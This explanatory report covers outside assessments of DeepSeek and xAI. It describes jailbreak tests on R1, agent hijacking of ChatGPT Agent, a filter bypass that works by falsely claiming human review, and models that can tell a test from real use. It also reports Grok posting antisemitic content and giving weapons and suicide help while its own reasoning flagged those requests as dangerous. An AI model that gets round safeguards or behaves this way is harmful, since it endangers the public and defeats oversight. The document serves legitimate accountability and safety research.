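# Outside assessments of AI developers that do not cooperate

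## What outsiders can examine without a developer's help

In an outside assessment, someone examines an AI developer's models or conduct without its help, using material that is public, bought, leaked or legally compelled. Governments, regulators, academics, campaign groups and journalists all do this. Since January 2025, they have mainly assessed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, and xAI, the American company behind the chatbot Grok.

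Assessors usually want to know what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack code or explain how to grow a pathogen, and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. Developers train model-level safeguards into the model so that it declines certain requests. System-level safeguards are filters around the model that block questions or answers. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while carrying out a task, such as booking travel or editing files, and the agent follows those instructions instead of doing the user's task.

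Two government bodies do much of this testing: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Most of its published work carries the old name.

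Developers mostly choose whether to help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Pre-deployment testing by an outside body needs the developer's consent. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September, six US companies signed a White House accord that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments.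 The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The EU goes somewhat further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent external evaluation of the riskiest models, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But the code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

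### Refusal, silence and no known request

"Did not cooperate" can mean that a company refused a request, that it never answered one, or that nobody asked, or at least left no public record of asking. A refusal is a decision, and it is fair to hold the company accountable for it. Silence is harder to interpret, since it could be company policy or the request may not have been read. If nobody asked, the company's absence from the work is not evidence of its attitude.

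A developer that does not reply to one person may still cooperate with others. For *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, a CyberScoop reporter asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment on legal protection for outside researchers. Neither company replied before publication, though both had already given government testers unusually deep access to their systems.

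The public record often does not show whether anyone asked the developer to cooperate. A tester who can download a model does not need to contact its developer first, and may not mention whether anyone did. Regulators do not always publish their correspondence. In such cases the accurate description is that no request is known, which is a weaker claim than saying the developer refused or ignored one.

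### Routes of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three grades by how far into a model it reaches. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole model, including the ability to train it further, or "fine-tune" it. The paper treats access, information about the model and time to test it as separate matters, which is useful here because an outsider can have plenty of one and none of another.

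Outsiders can examine a model most deeply when its developer releases it as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) and run them on their own computers. Testers then get white-box access and as much time as they like. They can fine-tune away the model's refusals to find out what it knows, and the developer cannot watch them or swap the model partway through. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights this way in 2025. Many invited evaluators get less than this. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often limit them to black-box access and to days of testing rather than weeks. The download leaves out everything around the model, including the filters on the developer's own app, so a poor result on the weights may overstate the danger to someone using the app. It also leaves out the history of how the developer trained and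 tested the model.

If a model's weights are secret, a tester can usually pay to use its application programming interface (API), through which software can send thousands of questions and log the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this method because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Refusals are hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge and decline to share it, or a filter may have caught the question before it reached the model. Charnock and colleagues add that guardrails on a released product can hide the full extent of the model's abilities, and that query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. A black-box test can therefore prove that a system will do something harmful, but is much worse at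 proving that it can't. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) concludes that the more scrutiny a situation calls for, the more access an auditor needs.

The consumer app is the product the public uses, with its hidden instructions, filters and age settings in place. Anyone with an account can test it, and nobody can dismiss a harmful reply there as a laboratory artefact. But samples tend to be small, because someone has to type the questions, and the company can change the app overnight, so results describe only the app as it was when tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that such changes can make even a thorough audit misleading within days or weeks.

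Outsiders can read a developer's published documents for free. The main ones are the model card (also called a system card), which reports on a model's testing, risks and safeguards, and the safety framework, which describes how the developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Outsiders can use these documents to compare what a developer promised with what it did, or notice that a promised document never appeared. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers still cannot learn the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A company that published no model card may still have tested its model.

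Current and former employees, and the documents they leak, can reveal what a company knew and when. Their accounts are usually partial and hard to check, and the people who give them take a real risk. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's recent AI safety law narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections.

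Only a legal demand obliges the company to answer. A regulator or court can order it to produce internal records that nobody could buy, but the statute limits what they can demand. For example, a data protection authority can ask what a company does with personal data, but would struggle to justify asking whether its model helps with nerve agents. The answers may also stay confidential, and a company with no staff or assets in the country has less reason to comply.

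### What cooperating companies hand over

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) illustrates the access that an outsider lacks. It describes a collaboration that began in May 2025, in which UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about weekly, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

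Anthropic had a similar arrangement. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the government testers received, including models at every level of protection, from none to full, design documents, and direct access to the scores its filters assign to each exchange. A tester can use the scores to tell how close a failed attack came to succeeding, while an outsider sees only that it was blocked. The testers found, among other things, that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filter. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single vulnerability.

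These accounts come from the companies and flatter them, but AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both provided non-public tools and safeguard details. The practice has since spread. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

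Assessors who work without a developer's help can choose their own questions and publish without permission. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who cooperate can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Time may also be short. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI also concedes that real attackers would not have the help it gave UK AISI, so some of the failures found in that testing would be much harder for them to find. By contrast, an attacker can find any jailbreak that an outsider finds with an ordinary account.

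### What stays out of sight

Outsiders cannot learn everything by buying or downloading a company's products, including which models it uses internally and has not released. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it never appears in a public product, so they want auditors to cover internal use.

Outsiders have just as little access to training records. Weights do not come with a list of the texts, or the outputs from other companies' models, used to train them. Even cooperating companies may withhold these records. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* lists training data among the things OpenAI and Anthropic shared, but neither company's own post mentions it.

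Outsiders generally cannot tell how hard it would be to steal a closed model's weights until a breach occurs. The question hardly arises for a model whose weights are already free to download. Outsiders also cannot see safety tests that a company ran but did not publish, so a developer that publishes no tests may have done careful work or none.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so any tester, invited or not, can miss a dangerous ability. Even with full cooperation, an auditor could not yet rule out serious deception by the company, according to Brundage and colleagues. They set out four levels of audit, of which only the highest could rule out such deception, and they judge the top two not yet feasible.

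### Bans, lawsuits and the safe harbor

Testers of a closed product work under the developer's rules. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argued in 2024 that the terms of service of leading companies prohibited safety research and in effect threatened researchers with bans or legal action. For example, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the image company Midjourney added account suspension or legal action to its terms as penalties for research into copyright problems of the kind an artist had exposed in its product. Other companies often enforced their terms loosely, but researchers could not tell in advance what would count as a violation.

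A ban can also expose researchers to legal risk beyond breach of contract. Banned researchers sometimes continue their work by opening new accounts or connecting through proxy servers. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that this may expose them to liability under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, joined others in asking the US Copyright Office for an exemption. In October 2024 the Office declined to grant one, though its decision eased the legal position for some techniques. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that good-faith AI research still lacks a clear legal safe harbor.

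A safe harbor here is a developer's promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. Under the 2024 proposal, developers would make that promise voluntarily, and over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection at the time.

Progress since then has been modest. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. Adopters promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support those whom third parties pursue. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research; a study of bias, for example,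 may not count as security research. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers and developers to create safe harbors for testers who follow established good practice. The developers least willing to cooperate are presumably also the least likely to join a voluntary scheme. Testers who run downloaded weights avoid most of these problems because they have no account to lose.

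### Five checks on whether an assessment changed anything

Companies change their products constantly, so it is easy to credit a critic with a change that would have happened anyway. Five checks help to judge whether an assessment led a company to change something.

1. The change came after the finding. If the company had already shipped the fix when it learned of the problem, the assessment did not cause it.
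2. The change matches the finding. A new age limit is no answer to a report about agent hijacking.
3. The company gave the finding as its reason. Many companies won't, sometimes on legal advice, so the lack of a statement weakens the case without sinking it.
4. A retest confirms the change. Until someone repeats the test, there is only an announcement.
5. No law, contract or rival cause explains the change better. A regulator's deadline, a large customer's demand or a routine new model could each produce the same result.

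A cooperative case shows how hard this standard is to meet. In July 2025 CAISI combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and credited CAISI by name. The timing, the match between the report and the fix, and the stated reason are all clear, and no other cause is apparent. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest of that particular fix, so even here one check is unconfirmed. When the developer says nothing, there is no stated reason either, and the case depends much more on a retest and on ruling out other causes.

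## Tests and regulators' orders after DeepSeek R1, January to summer 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests. DeepSeek had reportedly spent about $6 million on training it, a small fraction of what its American rivals spent. DeepSeek released the model's weights and also ran a free chatbot on the web and in an app, which millions of people installed within days.

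Outsiders had good reason to act quickly. People were already entering private information into a service that stored its data in China, and developers were building products on the weights. DeepSeek had said little about safety testing and did not publish safety data for R1 until September 2025, in the journal *Nature*. Security companies also had a commercial motive, since findings about such a widely discussed product would bring them publicity. The two best-known early reports came from companies that sell protection against the kind of problem they found, which is a reason to examine their methods closely but not to dismiss their results.

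### A jailbreak test for under $50

At the end of January, Cisco published a test of R1 by its researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests covering areas such as cybercrime and misinformation, and a program searched for a jailbreak for each one. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak. The researchers set the models to "temperature 0", which removes most of the randomness from replies, and people checked the software's classification of refusals. The whole test cost less than $50.

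The program succeeded on all 50 requests with R1. It succeeded on 26% with o1, according to SecurityWeek, and on 36% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Futurism pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1, which also has downloadable weights, did almost as badly as R1, with the program succeeding on 96% of requests. A reader commenting under Cisco's post put the program's success rate with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 86%.

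Fifty prompts are enough to support some of these conclusions. If R1's true attack success rate across HarmBench were below about 94%, all 50 randomly chosen prompts would succeed less than one time in twenty. The gap between R1's 50 successes and o1's 13 is also far too large to be due to chance. But chance could easily produce the two-prompt gap between R1 and Llama. And with about seven prompts per category, the test can't show whether R1 was weaker on, say, chemical weapons than on harassment.

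The score also shows less than the headlines implied. It shows that a persistent attacker with a search program could get R1 to comply, not that R1 would answer any harmful question a user typed. It does not show that the answers would have helped a criminal, because the researchers counted affirmative answers and did not report whether the instructions worked.

Cisco's test provides no evidence for its suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Llama 3.1, which was neither a reasoning model nor cheap to train, failed nearly as often. A simpler explanation, suggested by one of Cisco's readers, is that DeepSeek put little effort into refusals. Others objected that R1 was a research model and that developers who build on it can add their own filters. That is a fair point about a company's customer-service bot, but someone who downloads the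 weights to misuse them will not add a filter.

Other testers reached similar conclusions that week. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Kela got DeepSeek to produce instructions for bombs and untraceable toxins and to invent personal information about people. Kela said this was partly because R1 shows its reasoning, which gives attackers more information to use.

Cisco did not mention contacting DeepSeek, and no reply from the company is known. The case fails the first of the five checks because no change in R1's safeguards is known to have followed. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025, it still found them easy to jailbreak.

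### The open database

Wiz, a cloud security company, examined DeepSeek's servers rather than its model. Its researchers listed about 30 publicly reachable DeepSeek web addresses, most of them harmless. Two had unusual open ports that led to a database that required no password. Wiz says it found the database within minutes.

The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys that DeepSeek's software used to identify itself, and details of its internal systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it and perhaps copied passwords and files from the server as well. Wiz says it did no more than list what was there. It is not known whether anyone else got in first. Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* reported no evidence of it, but Wiz's technology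 chief, Ami Luttwak, told reporters that the hole was so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

Wiz did not know whom to contact at DeepSeek, a young company that reportedly had no public relations staff, so its researchers wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Someone locked the database within half an hour. Luttwak's estimate in The Jerusalem Post was "less than an hour". Wiz never got a reply, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*.

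DeepSeek fixed the problem minutes after the warning, without responding or giving a reason. The warning probably prompted the fix, since the fix matched it exactly and it is hard to think of another cause that would have arisen in the same half hour. Wiz reported that the database was secure, which is close to a retest because anyone can check from outside whether a port is still open. Of all the early episodes, this is the clearest case of an outsider causing a change, and it required no cooperation from DeepSeek beyond reading the warning.

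### Italy's blocking order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, on 28 January and gave them 20 days to answer. According to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), the authority asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its models and, if DeepSeek had gathered personal data from the web, how it told the people concerned.

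DeepSeek answered the next day. According to the order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

The Garante confirmed that on 30 January the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but found that the website still opened from Italy and that people with existing accounts could still use the service. The authority therefore concluded that the GDPR applied, because the regulation covers a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not the company considers itself to have entered the market.

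The same day, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation. The order amounted to a ban, because a chatbot can't run without processing what its users type. In the order, the Garante found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, had no representative in the EU, published its privacy policy only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and stored the data in China without the required safeguards. It called the company's reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its announcement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025).

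DeepSeek's refusal was unusually plain. It received and understood the questions but denied that the authority had any power to ask them. The one visible change, the app's removal from stores, came after the questions but before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. The questions probably did, since the app disappeared within about a day. But the removal did little to address them, because it did not affect data already in China and the website stayed up.

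The order seems to have had limited effect even on that, since officials at a different Italian authority were putting questions to the chatbot for a case in December 2025. Greece's data protection authority, the Hellenic DPA, also opened an investigation of the app. No final decision in the Garante's investigation or outcome of the Greek one is known.

### South Korea's negotiated return

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also began by sending written questions to DeepSeek's headquarters, in late January. It then analysed the service and found that it was sending user information to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok (The Korea Times, 2025). DeepSeek acknowledged the shortcomings and promised to cooperate. The commission judged that the fixes would take time and recommended suspending the service in the meantime, and DeepSeek agreed.

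The suspension stopped South Koreans from downloading the app from 6 p.m. on 15 February, but those who already had it could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The commission advised existing users not to enter personal information. An official said he knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* contrasts this with Italy, where the authorities imposed the stop.

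On 24 April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission became the first regulator to publish findings on DeepSeek. It found that the company had sent South Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One recipient, ByteDance's cloud affiliate Volcano Engine, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek argued that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers were needed to improve security and the user interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required sending whole prompts.

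By then DeepSeek had already changed a good deal. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) dates most of the changes:

- On 17 March it added a setting that lets users keep their prompts out of AI training.
- On 28 March it submitted a revised privacy policy.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano.
- During the inquiry it also added an age check, fixed several security weaknesses, and deleted a clause saying that it recorded users' typing rhythms. DeepSeek said that it had never collected such data and had written the clause too early, while still designing the service.
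- On 28 April it published a Korean-language privacy policy with a separate section for South Korea, which names the four foreign recipients and says that users may refuse the transfer.

The app returned to the stores the same day. DeepSeek had accepted the commission's recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The recommendations were not binding in themselves, but South Korean law treats a company that accepts such recommendations within 10 days as if it had received an enforceable order, and requires it to report on its progress within 60 days.

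The timing of DeepSeek's changes is strong evidence that the commission influenced them, as is the fact that nearly every change addressed a specific complaint. DeepSeek's own explanation also supports this, since it admitted that it had given South Korean privacy law too little thought. Some of the changes might have happened anyway. Rival chatbots already let users opt out of training, for example, and DeepSeek could have copied them. It is harder to find another reason for DeepSeek to cut off Volcano during an inquiry into Volcano.

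There is little evidence that anyone checked what happened to the prompts DeepSeek had sent to Volcano. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that the commission had told DeepSeek to delete them immediately. When the app came back, an official said that nobody had yet confirmed the deletion. The commission promised at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but the basis is a finding issued during a competition for good administrative practice.

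### Italy again: warnings about false answers

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case on 2 April 2025. It alleged that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about "hallucinations", false or invented statements that chatbots present as fact. The only notice said answers were "for reference only", and it appeared in English even when users wrote in Italian.

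The authority tried to send DeepSeek the notice in April, heard nothing, and published it in its bulletin on 16 June instead. DeepSeek first responded on 27 August, when it asked to see the case file. By mid-September it had hired lawyers in Milan, proposed remedies and attended a hearing. The lawyers' letter expressed the company's keen interest in working with the authority (AGCM, *PS12942*, 2025). Eight months earlier, the same two DeepSeek companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy.

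The authority accepted the proposals on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. Its decision, AGCM (2025), records four commitments. DeepSeek would put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and on the sign-up page, add another to answers on medical, legal and financial matters, translate its terms of use into Italian, and work to reduce hallucinations in its models. It had 90 days to carry these out. With the Italian terms, DeepSeek would be adapting its site for a specific country for the first time. It would show them by default to anyone connecting from an Italian internet address, which is hard to reconcile with having no plans to enter the Italian market.

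The commitments on wording are easy to check and answer the complaint directly. In April 2026 AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reported that the permanent warnings were in place. But the promise of fewer hallucinations sets no target and names no test, so nobody could say whether DeepSeek had kept it. According to the lawyers' letter, DeepSeek had also already taken several of the measures, such as connecting the model to live web search and training it to avoid invented answers. The authority can fairly be credited with the warnings, but probably not with any drop in false answers, which every AI developer was working towards anyway.

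Italy's antitrust authority closed parallel cases against Mistral, a French developer, and NOVA AI, a Turkish chatbot service, on similar terms, so it did not single out DeepSeek for being Chinese. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reported a 120-day compliance window before fines became possible.

Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, declined a request for its opinion, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. The competition authority disagreed and ran a small test, typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was fine and asked how the official was. AGCom reserved the right to act, so it could still bring a further case, but no action by it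 is known.

### The House Select Committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, both backed the report. It accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and of slanting its answers to suit the Chinese government. It also judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models by training on their outputs, a technique called distillation, and said that the company appeared to rely on Nvidia chips, including types that US rules barred from sale to China.

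The evidence for these claims varied in quality. DeepSeek stated in its own privacy policy that it stored data in China. The evidence of a link to China Mobile was weaker. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, had found code connected to China Mobile in DeepSeek's web login page that February, but had not seen any data reach China Mobile in its tests from North America. A week after the committee's report, the South Korean commission used DeepSeek's own documents to establish that it was passing users' prompts to Volcano, a Chinese company.

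Anyone with an account could confirm that the chatbot avoided subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. The distillation charge relied heavily on OpenAI, which told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its protections to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI was in a position to know, but it was also a competitor that had urged the US government to restrict Chinese models. The claims about chips relied on press reports and industry estimates, because nobody outside the company could count its hardware.

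The committee exists to investigate and counter the Chinese government, and it was arguing for policy, including tighter export controls. It also wrote to Nvidia demanding details of the company's sales in Asia, in the same week that Nvidia disclosed new US limits on selling its H20 chip to China. These aims don't make the findings false, but the report was mainly addressed to Congress and the administration. There is no known request from the committee to DeepSeek, nor any known change by DeepSeek after the report.

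### Which criticism DeepSeek acted on

The simplest explanation for this record is that some problems were much easier for DeepSeek to fix than others. Wiz reported one fault, which an engineer could fix in minutes without conceding anything. The fault also endangered DeepSeek itself, since an intruder could have taken its keys as well as its users' chats. To satisfy Cisco's researchers, DeepSeek would have had to retrain the model, perhaps making it less useful, and it could not have recalled the copies that people had already downloaded. Nobody with power over the company was asking it to retrain. DeepSeek could not have fully met some of the demands in the House report, because Chinese law limits what a chatbot in China may say about politics.

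Access to a market mattered too, but the Italian privacy case shows that it wasn't enough by itself. Italy and South Korea both threatened DeepSeek's access to their markets over much the same complaints, and DeepSeek gave up the Italian market but negotiated with South Korea. It may have valued South Korea more. The South Korean commission's chairman said in March that DeepSeek had told him it considered the market important, Asia Business Daily reported. South Korea also offered a list of fixes and a way back into the app stores, while Italy imposed its ban two days after asking its first question. DeepSeek had denied being subject to the law, though, which left the Garante little to negotiate.

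DeepSeek's later turnabout with the AGCM has more than one possible explanation. Adding a warning banner is far easier than reorganising how a company handles Europeans' data. DeepSeek also had Italian lawyers by September, whereas in January it was a small company coping with sudden fame and, by its own account, large-scale attacks on its servers. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

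Broad criticism sometimes helped, however. DeepSeek's repairs during the South Korean inquiry included fixes for security weaknesses that foreign media had already reported. Press coverage alone had not visibly prompted the company to act, but it gave the commission specific fixes to request.

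## Grok 4's release without a safety report, July and August 2025

Unlike DeepSeek, which had said little about safety before it released R1, xAI had put promises in writing, so outsiders could compare its actions with those promises.

### The draft framework and its deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other organisations each made a voluntary commitment to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025. The draft (xAI, 2025) named public tests that the company might use to measure a model's knowledge of weapons, hacking skills and honesty. xAI had not yet chosen the scores that would count as too dangerous, and wrote "X%" in place of a limit, with an example in brackets. It also promised that people inside and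 outside the company would red-team Grok's safeguards, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.

The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it may not have covered Grok 4. But xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version of the draft within three months, which set a deadline of 10 May.

In February, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, reported that most of the companies that had made commitments in Seoul, including xAI, had not fully met them. In May, the group found that xAI had also missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published in July, the Future of Life Institute urged xAI to strengthen the draft and publish its test results in future model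 cards. xAI published the final framework on 20 August, more than three months late and six weeks after it released Grok 4.

### The posts of 8 July

Grok replies to users in public on X, the social network that xAI owns. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok stopped replying in text that afternoon and posted only images, then stopped posting those too. xAI began deleting the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. Neither X nor xAI answered NPR's request for comment.

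Outsiders looked for the cause in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. xAI publishes these prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, at first guessed that this line was the cause.

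xAI apologised late on 11 July and gave a different explanation. It blamed "deprecated code", meaning outdated instructions that had slipped back into the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering. The fault lasted 16 hours, according to Ticong (2025), in *Grok's Meltdown*, and xAI insisted that the underlying model was not the cause. But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, noted that the instructions xAI now blamed did not appear among the prompts it had published. Anyone who had relied on the GitHub page to learn what Grok's instructions were had been reading an incomplete set.

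The explanation also doesn't fully rule out a fault in the model. Willison passed on a reader's argument that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism, so xAI must have trained Grok to resist it less. This was an untested impression, but a reasonable one, because safety training is supposed to hold up against bad instructions, whether they come from a user or from the company's own mistake.

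### Grok 4 arrives without a model card

xAI launched Grok 4 in a livestream on the evening of 9 July. Subscribers could use it for $30 a month, and developers could reach it through the API. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave it 73 on its index of model intelligence, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on 70. On that measure it was the most capable of the leading models, and xAI had published no model card for it.

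xAI had not joined the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on their most powerful models. But Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that the Seoul commitments also called for openness about a model's capabilities, unsuitable uses and risk assessments. Nolan asked xAI whether a card existed or was on the way. The company did not reply.

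Two researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the release in posts collected in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He objected that xAI had not published a card or any results from safety or dangerous-capability tests, and wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He added that even DeepSeek's R1 at least sometimes needed a jailbreak. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems too, having both released models before publishing their cards, but argued that they at least did some testing before release and documented it, while xAI did not.

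Both men worked for companies that stood to gain if customers lost trust in Grok. Barak acknowledged this, writing that he had been reluctant to post about a competitor. The conflict of interest matters little for the complaint about the missing card, because anyone could confirm that xAI hadn't published one. It is more of a concern for Marks's suggestion that xAI had done no testing, which neither man could check from outside the company.

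Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that it was false to suggest xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and that it had run such tests. He was better placed to know than the critics, though he had a tie to the company, and he gave no results. He also did not address the charge that xAI had documented nothing. Marks had also asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards, and nobody outside the company could tell.

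xAI responded faster to outsiders on a narrower problem. Soon after the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial topics. Within a week xAI had acknowledged the behaviour and explained that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for its maker's. xAI then changed the system prompt and published the new text. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to an instruction against such searches, which suggests that the first wording had not been enough. Changing a few lines of a prompt took xAI little effort, and users' screenshots had made the fault embarrassing.

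### One tester's two days

*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), posted anonymously on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, reports the most detailed early test of Grok 4's refusals. On 10 and 11 July, the tester asked the model for help with chemical and nuclear weapons, a dangerous bacterium, an illegal drug, extremist propaganda and suicide. Grok helped in every category. The tester avoided elaborate tricks and so did not consider the results jailbreaks. In several cases, the reasoning summary shown to users described the request as dangerous or illegal, but Grok answered it anyway.

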